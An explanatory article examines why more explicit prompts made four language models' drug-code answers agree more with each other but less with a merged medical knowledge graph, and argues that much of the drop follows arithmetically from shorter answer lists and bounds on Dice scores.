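# Why more explicit prompts can raise agreement between language models while lowering agreement with a reference knowledge base

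## What is compared when models are checked against each other and against a knowledge base?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a great deal of text to answer questions in ordinary language. Its wrong answers read much like its right ones, so anyone who relies on it for facts needs a way to check them. One way is to compare its answers with a knowledge base, a collection of facts that experts have vetted. How closely they match is the model's reference agreement. Another way is to ask several models the same question and see how closely their answers match, which is their inter-model agreement. The two measures are different, although models that all know the facts will match both the knowledge base and each other. Both measures also depend on how the evaluator words the question.

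### What makes a prompt more explicit

*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting, defines a prompt as an input that guides the output of a generative AI model. Evaluators usually write a template, a fixed text with a gap that a program fills for each question, for example with the name of a different disease. One change to the template can therefore shift every answer in an experiment.

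A template might produce the prompt "Which drugs treat 401.9?" In ICD-9-CM, an older system for recording diagnoses, 401.9 is the code for essential hypertension, the common form of high blood pressure. An evaluator can make this prompt more explicit in four ways. The prompt can identify the input by naming the disease and the coding system. It can define terms such as "treat", which might cover only the drugs a regulator has approved for the disease or every drug doctors prescribe for it. It can narrow the scope, for instance to single substances, so that a drug class such as "beta blockers" no longer counts as an answer. It can also specify the format, by asking for one machine-readable entry per drug with a name and a code.

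These kinds overlap in practice. A format with one slot for a drug name and one for its code also narrows the scope, because it discourages answers that name a whole class of drugs. An experimenter who adds the disease name and the format together cannot tell which of them changed the answers.

Software developers regularly use most of these devices. *Prompts in the Wild* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2026) collected 57,640 prompts from public code and used a language model to sort their instructions into 42 kinds. Constraints and restrictions made up 11% of the instructions, format requirements 9.7% and descriptions of the input 7.1%. Definitions of terms were not among the ten most frequent kinds. The collection leaves out companies' private code, but it suggests that prompt writers often specify the format of an answer while leaving the model to guess what the key words mean.

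A model has to fill in whatever a prompt leaves open. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) call a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. They tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 on 60 requirements across three tasks, with prompts that stated only some of the requirements. The rate at which a model met a requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points across prompts that did not state it, more than twice the standard deviation across prompts that did. This result concerns the same model under different prompts, but it gives a reason to expect that a more explicit prompt will also make different models' answers more similar, because it leaves them fewer choices to make differently.

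### The reference knowledge base

A reference knowledge base is a curated store of facts that an evaluator uses as an answer key. Many are knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, such as "amlodipine *treats* essential hypertension."

Researchers were checking language models against knowledge bases before today's chatbots existed. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) took facts from public collections such as Wikidata and turned each into a sentence with a blank, like "Dante was born in ___". They counted a model as knowing the fact if it filled the blank correctly. They wrote the templates by hand and found that, for some relations, changing the wording improved or worsened the same model's results. They concluded that their scores were a lower bound on what the models knew.

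In medicine, university groups and public institutions do most of the curating. A typical source is DrugCentral, which researchers in New Mexico and Romania maintain. *Exploring DrugCentral* (Halip, Avram and colleagues, 2023) reports 11,775 pairs in the database, each matching a drug with a disease or condition for which it is indicated. The pairs from before 2012 came from an earlier data project called OMOP, and since then curators have added new ones by hand from approved drug labels. An evaluator who wants to combine several databases also needs a dictionary to match their codes, because they may use different codes for the same disease. The US National Library of Medicine publishes the largest such dictionary, the Unified Medical Language System, which covers about 3.53 million concepts from 195 vocabularies (*UMLS 2026AA Release Available*, NLM Technical Bulletin, 2026).

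Experts have not necessarily checked every line of a "curated" source. In *InContext*, Moodley, Rieswijk and colleagues (2021) warn that software extracted many of the listed uses from text, and that some may be inaccurate or imprecise. Tudor Oprea, one of the paper's co-authors, is also an author of the DrugCentral paper. The sources are also not independent of each other. Brown and Patel explain in *A standard database for drug repositioning* that they took the approved uses in their database, repoDB, from DrugCentral, so a graph that merges the two does not provide independent confirmation of those uses.

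Evaluators accept these flaws because expert review is expensive. In *Can LLMs Support Medical Knowledge Imputation?*, Yao, Sannabhadti and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could supply missing links between diseases and drugs. Clinician review would have taken too much time and money at scale, so they merged several existing sources into one graph and scored the models against it. Evaluators can use such a graph to score thousands of answers at once, in the same way every time.

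The reference also has limited coverage, so an answer missing from it may be wrong, or the reference may have a gap. An answer that the reference neither supports nor contradicts is *not covered*, although a simple scoring program will count it as an error. Fixed questions add another bias because they test only what the designers thought to ask. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, instead ask models to tell everything they know about each of 10,000 entities, then check the resulting statements against reference texts. This tests a wider range of facts, but the results still depend on what the reference texts contain.

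### Measuring the overlap between two lists

A question like "which drugs treat this disease?" has many right answers, so the evaluator compares lists. Let $G$ be the list a model gives and $K$ the list in the reference. Write $|G|$ for the number of items in $G$, $G \cap K$ for the items the two lists share, and $G \cup K$ for all the distinct items in the two together. Then:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{|G \cap K|}{|G|} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{|G \cap K|}{|K|}$$

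$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{|G \cap K|}{|G \cup K|} \qquad \text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|G \cap K|}{|G| + |K|}$$

Precision is the share of the model's answers that the reference contains. Recall is the share of the reference's answers that the model gives. Wrong additions do not lower recall, so a model that listed every drug would have perfect recall. Jaccard similarity and the Dice coefficient both run from 0 to 1, and both wrong additions and omissions lower them. The success rate is a cruder measure that gives a model one point for a question if at least one of its answers is in the reference.

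Dice against a reference is the same number as the F1 score, the usual way of combining precision and recall into one figure (their harmonic mean). Dividing the top and bottom of the Dice formula by $|G \cap K|$ shows why:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2}{\dfrac{|G|}{|G \cap K|} + \dfrac{|K|}{|G \cap K|}} = \frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{\text{Precision}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{Recall}}} = \frac{2 \times \text{Precision} \times \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}} = F_1$$

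The identity holds for any two sets. *Hierarchical combinatorial deep learning architecture for pancreas segmentation* gives the same derivation for areas of a medical scan. A low Dice score against a reference can therefore come from low precision, low recall, or both, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

Jaccard and Dice carry the same information on different scales, since Dice = 2 × Jaccard / (1 + Jaccard). In *Do LLMs Understand Context?* (2026), for example, three medical students matched facts between two sets of knowledge graphs. The lowest Jaccard score between any two students was 0.9433, which the formula converts to 0.9708, the F1 score reported with it.

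To illustrate the measures, suppose the reference lists eight drugs for essential hypertension: amlodipine, lisinopril, losartan, hydrochlorothiazide, ramipril, valsartan, atenolol and chlorthalidone. Model 1 returns amlodipine, lisinopril, losartan and metoprolol. Model 2 returns amlodipine, lisinopril, metoprolol and spironolactone.

| Comparison | Shared drugs | Precision | Recall | Jaccard | Dice |
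|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 and reference | 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/8 = 0.38 | 3/9 = 0.33 | 6/12 = 0.50 |
| Model 2 and reference | 2 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 2/10 = 0.20 | 4/12 = 0.33 |
| Model 1 and Model 2 | 3 | n/a | n/a | 3/5 = 0.60 | 6/8 = 0.75 |

Precision and recall require treating one list as correct, so the last row, which compares the two models, has neither. Jaccard and Dice treat both lists alike, so evaluators can also use them between models. Both models list metoprolol and the reference does not, which raises the agreement between the models and lowers each model's agreement with the reference. Doctors do prescribe metoprolol for high blood pressure, so the reference is incomplete here. But if both models had instead named digoxin, a heart drug that does not treat high blood pressure, every number in the table would be the same.

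Other tasks ask for a choice among fixed labels, such as "correct" and "incorrect", so two raters will often match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it also works with more than two raters or with missing ratings. Schulhoff and colleagues report that two annotators who sorted 300 papers for their survey agreed on 92% of them, but kappa and alpha were both 81%, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 58%. Neither statistic suits open lists of drugs well. If the thousands of drugs that neither model names counted as agreements, almost any pair of models would score close to perfect agreement.

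### Agreement without an answer key

Many questions have no answer key, and experts are scarce. Evaluators then turn to other models because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) notes, models are cheaper, faster and more plentiful than human annotators. If several models give the same answer, evaluators assume it is probably right.

That inference needs a premise, namely that the models err independently, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by another on the same question no more likely. Suppose two models judge a set of false claims, and one wrongly accepts 10% of them while the other wrongly accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim in 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of cases. This event, in which two models accept the same false claim or give the same wrong answer, is *false agreement*. But the two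 error rates do not settle how often it happens. As Gorbett and colleagues point out, it could reach 5%, ten times the independent figure, if the weaker model repeats every mistake of the better one. In general, for error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$,

$$\text{False agreement} = p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the error correlation, which is above zero when the models are wrong together more often than independent errors would produce. With the error rates above and a correlation of 0.3, false agreement comes to about 2.5%.

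When two models agree, both may know the answer, or they may have a shared prior, a tendency to favour the same answers whatever the question's details. Open questions seem to make agreement even more convincing as a sign of knowledge, because there are so many ways to be wrong. The copy of the ATC drug classification that Yao and colleagues used has 6,440 entries, so two models that picked wrong codes at random would hardly ever pick the same one.

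Statistical methods for estimating raters' error rates without an answer key go back to Dawid and Skene in 1979, and they typically assume that errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Gorbett and colleagues write that people who use one language model to check another almost never test this assumption, and the studies that have tested it, including theirs, find correlated errors.

Earlier researchers had the same difficulty with a single model. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built a test called ParaRel from 328 sentence patterns that express 38 relations in different words. For example, "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" both leave the television network blank. They defined consistency as the share of pattern pairs for which a model fills the blank the same way, and they measured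 accuracy separately. The most consistent model, BERT-large, was 61.1% consistent and 48.1% accurate. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for a relation was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

Training a smaller version of BERT to give matching answers, without the usual word-prediction training alongside, raised consistency from 58.2% to 80.8% but lowered accuracy from 45.6% to 16.9%. With both kinds of training together, consistency and accuracy each rose a little. Consistency was still some evidence of knowledge. BERT-large gave matching answers 65.2% of the time on facts it got right with at least one wording, and 48.1% of the time on the rest. These models are long obsolete, but when different models are compared with each other, their answers can likewise agree without being true.

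ParaRel holds the model and the meaning of the question fixed and varies the wording, whereas a study of explicit prompts gives several models the same wording and varies how much it specifies. In such a study, agreement between models can easily rise while agreement with the reference falls. If Model 1 in the hypertension example replaces losartan with spironolactone, the two models' lists become identical. The Dice coefficient between them rises from 0.75 to 1, but Model 1's Dice score against the reference falls from 0.50 to 0.33. Yao and colleagues found this kind of divergence across a whole experiment. As their prompts became more detailed, four models' drug lists became more similar to each other and less similar to the knowledge graph. If the added detail had simply helped the models retrieve what they knew, both kinds of agreement should have risen.

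## What did the study that reported the trade-off do and find?

In a March 2025 paper, Yao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Southern California mainly studied whether language models could fill gaps in medical knowledge graphs, a task known as imputation. They tested this by asking models about diseases whose drugs a reference graph already listed. The trade-off between agreement among models and agreement with the reference graph was one of several results, and they gave it a single paragraph.

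### The two coding systems

Each prompt contained a disease code, and the model was supposed to answer with drug codes. A model that could name the drugs that treat a disease could therefore still score badly if it couldn't match the codes to the diseases and drugs.

The disease codes came from ICD-9-CM. The National Center for Health Statistics, in *International Classification of Diseases, Ninth Revision, Clinical Modification (ICD-9-CM)*, called it the official US system for coding hospital diagnoses and procedures. A code begins with three digits for a broad category, and the digits after the point add detail. In the *ICD-9-CM Tabular List of Diseases (FY12)*, for example, 250 is diabetes mellitus. The fourth digit gives the complication (0 for none, 4 for kidney problems), and the fifth gives the type of diabetes and whether it is uncontrolled. So 250.00 is uncomplicated diabetes of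 type II or an unspecified type, and 250.01 is uncomplicated type I diabetes. The last digit matters greatly for treatment because metformin tablets are a usual first drug for type II, while people with type I need insulin.

ICD-9-CM was already out of date in 2025. *2014 ICD-9-CM Diagnosis Code 250.00* lists the code as valid for US billing only up to September 30, 2015. The researchers justify their choice on the grounds that health systems worldwide use ICD and ATC codes. A more practical reason may be that they took disease frequencies from a hospital in Portugal. Portugal used ICD-9-CM until the end of 2016, according to *Why is the data quality of hospital morbidity so heterogeneous?*, a survey of Portuguese clinical coders.

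The drug codes came from the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) classification, which the World Health Organization's Collaborating Centre for Drug Statistics Methodology in Oslo maintains. The centre's *Structure and principles* illustrates the classification's five levels with metformin. A is the digestive tract and metabolism, A10 is drugs used in diabetes, A10B is drugs other than insulin that lower blood glucose, A10BA is the chemical family of biguanides, and A10BA02 is metformin.

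The classification is meant for statistics on drug use and is awkward for looking up treatments. A drug normally gets one code, based on its main use or its mechanism, even if doctors prescribe it for several diseases. But it gets several codes if it comes in forms or strengths with clearly different uses. Prednisolone, a steroid, has seven, including separate ones for tablets, eye drops and enemas.

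### The reference graph

Yao and colleagues took 14,850 treatment links from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), 13,558 from repoDB, 11,138 from DrugCentral, and 7,659 from PrimeKG, a knowledge graph for precision medicine. The sources identify diseases and drugs differently. DrugCentral and repoDB link entries in DrugBank, a drug database, to UMLS disease concepts, while PrimeKG links DrugBank entries to diseases in another vocabulary, Mondo.

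To bring the links into one format, the researchers ran multi-hop searches in a graph database, following chains of links from one vocabulary to the next. A chain might run from an ICD-9-CM code to the matching UMLS disease, then to a drug linked to it as a treatment, and then to the drug's ATC code. The searches produced 105,290 links between ICD-9-CM and ATC codes, which the researchers treated as the ground truth.

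This total is surprisingly large, because the four sources have only 47,205 treatment links combined, and some of those are duplicates, since repoDB draws on DrugCentral. The conversion to codes must have more than doubled the number of links. Yao and colleagues do not comment on this, but it probably happened because one disease can match many ICD-9-CM codes and one drug can match several ATC codes. Category 250 alone contains 40 five-digit codes. If the search attached all seven prednisolone codes to a disease, the reference would count the eye drops and the enemas among the disease's treatments, and a model that gave only the code for the tablets would get credit for one of the seven.

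### Four models and thirty diseases

The researchers queried four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, and Perplexity-R1 and Perplexity-Sonar from Perplexity, a company best known for its AI search engine. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI launches new ultra-fast AI search model Sonar*, Perplexity made the early-2025 version of Sonar by further training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for search.

It is less clear what "Perplexity-R1" was. It may have been r1-1776, which the April 2025 documentation for LlamaIndex, a programming toolkit, described as an offline model that does not use Perplexity's search. It may also have been Sonar Reasoning Pro, which combines DeepSeek R1 with real-time search, according to Lyzr, a platform for building AI agents. The difference matters because two models that use the same search engine may agree as a result of retrieving the same web pages.

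Yao and colleagues report average scores for 30 sampled ICD-9-CM codes "weighted by their frequency" in the Portuguese hospital's system, which held 9,798,305 patient records. This could mean that common diseases counted for more in the averages, or that they were more likely to be sampled. The success rates suggest the second reading. The four distinct values in the text are 0.6333, 0.7667, 0.90 and 0.9667, which match 19, 23, 27 and 29 out of 30. Averages weighted by hospital frequency would hardly ever be whole thirtieths. If the other averages are also unweighted, a rare disease in the sample counted as much as a common one.

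### The three prompts

Prompt A gave the model an ICD code and asked for "the ATC code" for the disease as a Python list, a format that programs can read. Prompt B also gave only the ICD code, but asked for all the ATC codes at level 5, which covers single substances such as metformin but not groups such as biguanides. Prompt C gave the disease's name and code and asked for treatments in JSON, another machine-readable format, with a drug name and an ATC code in every entry.

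The researchers describe C as the most detailed of the three prompts, but the prompts do not increase steadily in detail. Prompt B narrows the scope of the answer. Prompt C identifies the input and specifies a fuller format, but it omits B's requests for *all* the drugs and for level 5.

Neither prompt A nor prompt B mentioned drugs or treatment. Diseases do not have ATC codes, so the model had to guess that the question was about the codes of drugs that treat the disease. It also had to identify the disease from a number. *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge* mentions that language models were known to be weak at this kind of task. Prompt C removed both difficulties, so one would expect it to produce the best answers. None of the prompts defined what counts as treating a disease.

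### The results

The table gives the values that Yao and colleagues report in their text.

| Measure | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Dice between two models | 0.32 (Perplexity-R1 and o3-mini) | 0.49 (Perplexity-R1 and o3-mini) | 0.85 (Perplexity-R1 and Perplexity-Sonar) |
| Highest Dice between a model and the reference | 0.14 (Perplexity-Sonar) | 0.06 (Perplexity-Sonar) | below 0.03 (all models) |
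| Recall | 0.0842 (Perplexity-Sonar); below 0.07 (others) | 0.0182 (Perplexity-R1); 0.0080 (o3-mini) | 0.0074 to 0.0149 (all models) |
| Success rate | 0.90 (Perplexity-R1); 0.7667 (GPT-4o) | 0.90 (Perplexity-Sonar); 0.6333 (GPT-4o) | 0.9667 (Perplexity-Sonar and GPT-4o); above 0.90 (others) |

If two models each list ten drugs for a disease, the Dice coefficients in the first row correspond to about three shared drugs (0.32), about five (0.49), and eight or nine (0.85). Jaccard similarity followed the same pattern.

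The row shows only the best-matched pair under each prompt, and the best pair under C is not the best pair under A. But agreement also rose within individual pairs. Since no pair scored above 0.32 under prompt A, Perplexity-R1 and Perplexity-Sonar must have gained at least 0.53 between A and C. GPT-4o and Perplexity-Sonar, which come from different companies, reached 0.82 under C, a gain of at least 0.50. A shared vendor or search engine cannot fully explain the rise.

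Agreement with the reference also fell for individual models. Perplexity-Sonar's Dice score against the reference fell from 0.14 to 0.06 and then to below 0.03, and Perplexity-R1's fell from 0.12 to 0.04 and then to below 0.03. These scores were low even under prompt A, where the two models that agreed most matched each other more than twice as closely as any model matched the reference.

Recall also fell between prompts A and B, from 0.0666 to 0.0182 for Perplexity-R1 and from 0.0365 to 0.0080 for o3-mini. Under prompt C, no model found more than 1.5% of the drug codes in the reference. Yao and colleagues conclude that language models "can recover a substantial portion of known treatments", which is hard to accept when their own best figure is 8.4%.

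Prompt C gave the models their highest success rate, although it gave them their worst results on two other measures of accuracy. GPT-4o, for example, named at least one drug from the reference for 29 of the 30 diseases under prompt C, compared with 23 under prompt A and 19 under prompt B. A model can name a listed drug for nearly every disease and still miss almost all the listed drugs only if the reference lists are long and its own lists are much shorter.

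### The proposed explanation

Yao and colleagues suggest that more explicit prompts "may inadvertently reinforce shared reasoning patterns or biases". On this view, the added detail pushed the models towards the same habitual answers, which often differed from those in the knowledge graph. The researchers conclude that more instruction does not guarantee better factual accuracy.

The researchers suggested this as a possibility but did not test it. A test would have to check whether the drugs that several models named and the reference lacked were wrong. The paper contains no such analysis, and it gives no example of a disease with the models' answers. The result could therefore reflect shared mistakes, or agreement on sensible treatments that the reference happens to omit. The second is a serious possibility because the study aimed to find treatments missing from knowledge graphs. The researchers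 acknowledge that their graph is incomplete, so they prefer to measure coverage by recall and success rate, which do not penalise additions. However, the trade-off is based on Dice and Jaccard scores, which do penalise them.

Earlier in the paper, they explain the fall in recall differently. They suggest that the JSON format in prompt C may have led models to give a small number of well-formed answers, and that the restriction to level 5 in prompt B may have narrowed the range of answers in a similar way. They do not connect this idea with the trade-off, although shorter lists would lower the Dice score against a long reference list even if every drug on them were correct. They should have considered this explanation for the trade-off before shared bias.

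### Limits of the design

Prompt C supplied the disease description, explicitly asked for treatments, requested drug names and fixed a JSON format, and the experiment did not separate the effects of these changes. The comparison between A and B is cleaner, because both prompts give only the code and ask for a Python list. From A to B, the best inter-model Dice rose from 0.32 to 0.49 while the best reference Dice fell from 0.14 to 0.06, so the description and the JSON format cannot account for all of the trade-off. B still differs from A in two ways, the word "all" and the requirement for level 5, so a better experiment would have added one element at a time.

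Prompt C produced both drug names and ATC codes, but Yao and colleagues do not say which they compared when scoring the answers. If they used the codes, a model that named the right drug but gave the wrong code would have been marked wrong. They also do not say how they scored an answer to prompt A that gave a group of drugs, such as A10BA, when the reference had a substance within that group.

The text reports neither precision nor the number of drugs the models listed, both of which would help to decide between the two explanations. If the shorter answers under prompt C were mostly in the reference, precision would have risen and it would be wrong to speak of bias. If precision fell along with recall, the models were converging on answers that the reference does not contain. The high success rate under C weakly supports the first explanation, since a short list has fewer chances to include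 a drug from the reference.

Thirty diseases is a small sample, and the researchers give no confidence intervals, though one can calculate them for the success rates. GPT-4o's 95% interval (Wilson's method) is 59% to 88% under prompt A, where it succeeded on 23 out of 30, and 46% to 78% under prompt B, where it succeeded on 19 out of 30. These intervals overlap so much that the drop from A to B may be chance. Calculating intervals for the Dice scores would require the results for each disease. The rise in inter-model agreement from 0.32 or less to 0.85 is probably too large to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

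Language models can also give different answers to the same question. Yao and colleagues tested this only on Perplexity-Sonar, with prompts A and B. They ran each prompt three times through the programming interface and three times through the public chat website. The answers varied between runs, and they varied more on the website. Answers from the two channels were also less similar to each other than answers from the same channel. The researchers attributed the difference to the website runs, each of which started a new conversation.

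This check needed to include prompt C. Two models are unlikely to agree closely if each one's answers vary widely between runs of the same prompt. If the vague wording of prompt A made every model's answers erratic and prompt C made them stable, agreement between models would rise because there was less random variation, without any new bias. The researchers could have measured how much of the rise came from this by running all four models repeatedly under all three prompts.

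The models tested are old by late 2026 standards. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT in February 2026, though it remained available to developers at the time. Newer models may recall drug codes much better, which could change every number in the table, but nobody appears to have checked. As of December 2026, there is no sign of a replication, a journal version, or a later paper that cites the study, so the only evidence for the trade-off in this form is one experiment with 30 diseases.

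## How much of the fall in agreement with the knowledge base is arithmetic?

The Dice scores against the reference fell because recall fell, and recall can fall simply because models give shorter lists. Shorter lists could account for the whole fall in reference agreement that Yao and colleagues reported.

### How list length changes the scores

Suppose the reference lists 200 drugs for a disease. A vague prompt leads two models to name 60 drugs each. Half of the drugs on each list are in the reference, and 20 drugs appear on both lists. A more explicit prompt leads the same models to name five drugs each. All of these are in the reference, and four appear on both lists.

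| Measure | 60-drug lists | 5-drug lists |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 30/60 = 0.50 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| Recall | 30/200 = 0.15 | 5/200 = 0.025 |
| Dice between a model and the reference | 60/260 = 0.23 | 10/205 = 0.049 |
| Dice between the two models | 40/120 = 0.33 | 8/10 = 0.80 |

The last two rows show the same trade-off as the experiment, even though the explicit prompt removed every wrong answer. The short lists are worse only because they are incomplete, which matters to someone filling gaps in a knowledge graph but isn't a sign of bias or error.

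If the shorter list has $a$ items and the longer has $b$, Dice cannot exceed $2a/(a+b)$. A model would therefore have to name at least 67 drugs to reach a Dice score of 0.5 against a 200-drug reference. Programs that search databases for similar sets use limits like this to save time. *Bitmap Filter* (2017) describes a "length filter" that skips pairs whose sizes alone rule out a high score.

Collecting more data does not remove the effect. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) derives a similar limit on the Jaccard distance between the vocabularies of two texts (one minus their Jaccard similarity). The minimum distance depends on the ratio of the texts' lengths but not on the lengths themselves, so two texts of unequal length from the same source would look different however long they were. Likewise, testing 3,000 diseases instead of 30 would make the scores in the drug experiment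 more precise but no fairer to short lists.

Unequal lengths do not explain every low score, though. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) compared the websites cited by the web and app versions of AI search services. Qwen's two versions cited 12.0 and 7.4 sites on average, and their Jaccard similarity was 0.19. It was still 0.19 after the researchers cut the lists to equal length, so the low score reflects a difference in which sites the versions cited.

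The lists in that study differed in length by less than a factor of two. The difference was probably much larger in the drug experiment, because the reference lists were very long. Yao and colleagues do not report their length, but their other results imply a minimum. A model that succeeds on a disease has found at least one of the listed codes, so its recall for that disease is at least one divided by the length of the list. Under prompt C, every model succeeded on more than 90% of the diseases, yet one model's average recall was only 0.0074. The reference lists for the diseases on which it succeeded must therefore have averaged more than 120 codes (0.90/0.0074 ≈ 122), which makes the 200-drug example plausible. The whole graph has only about five links per disease code, so the sampled diseases had unusually long lists, presumably because they were common.

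### The highest Dice score that recall allows

Recall also sets a limit on Dice, which makes it possible to check the published scores without knowing how long any list was. Write $P$ for precision and $R$ for recall. Dice is their harmonic mean, and precision cannot exceed 1, so $1/P$ is at least 1:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{P} + \dfrac{1}{R}} \;\le\; \frac{2}{1 + \dfrac{1}{R}} = \frac{2R}{1+R}$$

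A model reaches this ceiling when every answer it gives is in the reference. The ceiling for Jaccard similarity is simply recall, because the model's answers and the reference together contain at least as many items as the reference alone.

The published scores are averages over 30 diseases, so the ceiling has to hold for averages too. It does, because the function $2R/(1+R)$ is concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards (its second derivative, $-4/(1+R)^3$, is negative). For a concave function, the average of the values is never higher than the value at the average, a rule known as Jensen's inequality. Let $w_i$ be the weight of disease $i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and let $\bar{R}$ be the average recall. Then:

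$$\sum_i w_i\,\text{Dice}_i \;\le\; \sum_i w_i\,\frac{2R_i}{1+R_i} \;\le\; \frac{2\bar{R}}{1+\bar{R}}$$

For example, if recall is 0 for one disease and 0.2 for another, the average of the two ceilings is 0.167, while the ceiling at the average recall of 0.1 is 0.182. It does not matter whether the researchers weighted the diseases equally or by frequency, as long as they used the same weights for recall and Dice.

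Yao and colleagues did not make this calculation, but it can be done with their published figures. Under prompt C, the highest recall of any model was 0.0149, which gives a ceiling of 2 × 0.0149/1.0149 = 0.029. With recall that low, all four models would have scored "below 0.03" against the reference even if every drug they named was right, so that result can't be used to judge their precision.

Dice barely depends on precision when recall is this low. With a recall of 0.0149, a model would score 0.029 if all its answers were in the reference and 0.023 if only 5% were. A fall in this score therefore cannot show that the models made more mistakes, although most readers would take it that way.

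### What the published scores imply about precision

The scores under prompts A and B are more informative, because they are reported as numbers and not just as below some limit. The harmonic mean is concave in precision and recall together, so the average Dice score is also at most the harmonic mean of the average precision and the average recall. Rearranging this gives a minimum for the average precision, written $\bar{P}$, in terms of the average Dice score $\bar{D}$:

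$$\bar{P} \;\ge\; \frac{\bar{D}\,\bar{R}}{2\bar{R} - \bar{D}}$$

The table applies both limits to the published figures. The Dice scores are published to only two decimals, so the last column uses the lowest value that rounds to each score (0.135 for 0.14, for example).

| Model and prompt | Average recall | Highest possible Dice | Reported Dice | Lowest possible average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
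| Perplexity-Sonar, prompt A | 0.0842 | 0.155 | 0.14 | 34% |
| Perplexity-R1, prompt A | 0.0666 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 42% |
| Perplexity-R1, prompt B | 0.0182 | 0.036 | 0.04 | 43% |
| Best recall, prompt C | 0.0149 | 0.029 | below 0.03 | no minimum |
| Worst recall, prompt C | 0.0074 | 0.015 | below 0.03 | no minimum |

In the third row, the reported Dice score is higher than the ceiling because of rounding (0.036 rounds to 0.04). Perplexity-R1 was therefore at or very near its ceiling under prompt B. At least four in ten of its answers were in the reference under prompt A and under prompt B. Its precision could still have fallen, for instance from 90% to 50%, or risen. These minimums assume the researchers calculated recall and Dice from the same answers, which the paper implies but does not state.

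The recall figures leave precision under prompt C almost entirely undetermined. Recall for one disease equals precision multiplied by the length of the model's list, divided by the length of the reference list. Perplexity-Sonar's average recall fell from 0.0842 under prompt A to at most 0.0149 under prompt C, a factor of at least 5.6. This could mean that its lists became roughly five or six times shorter with the same precision, or that its precision fell by a similar factor with lists of the same length. Yao and colleagues suspected shorter lists, but confirming this would require the model's answers.

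The recall of 0.0842 under prompt A seems a little high. Against a list of 200 codes, it means about 17 correct codes, which is a lot for a prompt that used the singular "the ATC code". A few diseases with short reference lists may have raised the average. Or the models may have answered with codes for whole groups of drugs, and the scoring program may have given credit for every drug in the group. In that case, prompt B would have lowered recall by requiring single substances, even if the models chose the same treatments.

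### What happens when researchers change the format and length of answers

Giordano and Razniewski reported the length of the models' answers in *Beyond Questions*, their May 2026 study. In one experiment, they gave three models six different prompts for the same 500 Wikipedia topics. Two of the prompts let the model describe facts in its own terms. In the other four, they asked for facts in the vocabulary of either Wikidata or Schema.org, a standard set of labels for information on web pages. Each vocabulary had a free prompt and a fixed prompt, and the fixed prompt allowed only the relations it listed.

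In the study, a language model acting as judge compared each sampled fact with passages from Wikipedia and other web pages, and labelled it as entailed, neutral or contradicted. Precision is the share of the model's facts that the judge labelled as entailed, so a neutral fact lowers precision as much as a contradicted one. Recall is the share of the reference's facts that the model's whole answer supports. The number of facts per entity is an average over all 500 topics, including those for which a model returned nothing.

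The next table compares GPTKB, one of the open-ended prompts, with the fixed Schema.org prompt. The scores are from the October 2026 version of the paper. A later revision raises precision but leaves recall unchanged. The F1 scores in the last column follow from the precision and recall that the paper's text gives for the fixed prompt.

| Model | Facts per entity, open | Facts per entity, fixed | F1, open | F1, fixed |
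|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0 | 7.7 | 0.340 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.5 | 15.0 | 0.300 | 0.21 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.3 | 7.9 | 0.112 | 0.12 |

All three models had their highest precision under the fixed Schema.org prompt (77.3% for GPT-5.4, 67.6% for DeepSeek and 57.9% for Llama), but F1 fell for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, whose answers became much shorter. GPT-5.4's recall under the fixed prompt was 11.7%, so even if the judge had confirmed every fact, its F1 could not have exceeded 0.21, compared with 0.340 under the open-ended prompt. Llama's answers did not get shorter, and its F1 rose slightly, but the rise is too small to distinguish from sampling error because the researchers checked only 1,000 facts in each direction.

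An earlier version of the paper also tested Kimi K2.5. Under the GPTKB prompt, the judge labeled 53.4% of Kimi's facts entailed, 45.6% neutral and 1.0% contradicted. Under the fixed Schema.org prompt, the figures were 77.2%, 22.4% and 0.4%. Almost all of the gain in precision came from a smaller share of facts that the reference did not cover, rather than a smaller share of false ones. But the breakdown depends heavily on how the judging works. In the latest version, the judge labels 11.5% of facts from 20 models as contradicted, so Kimi's 1.0% is probably too low.

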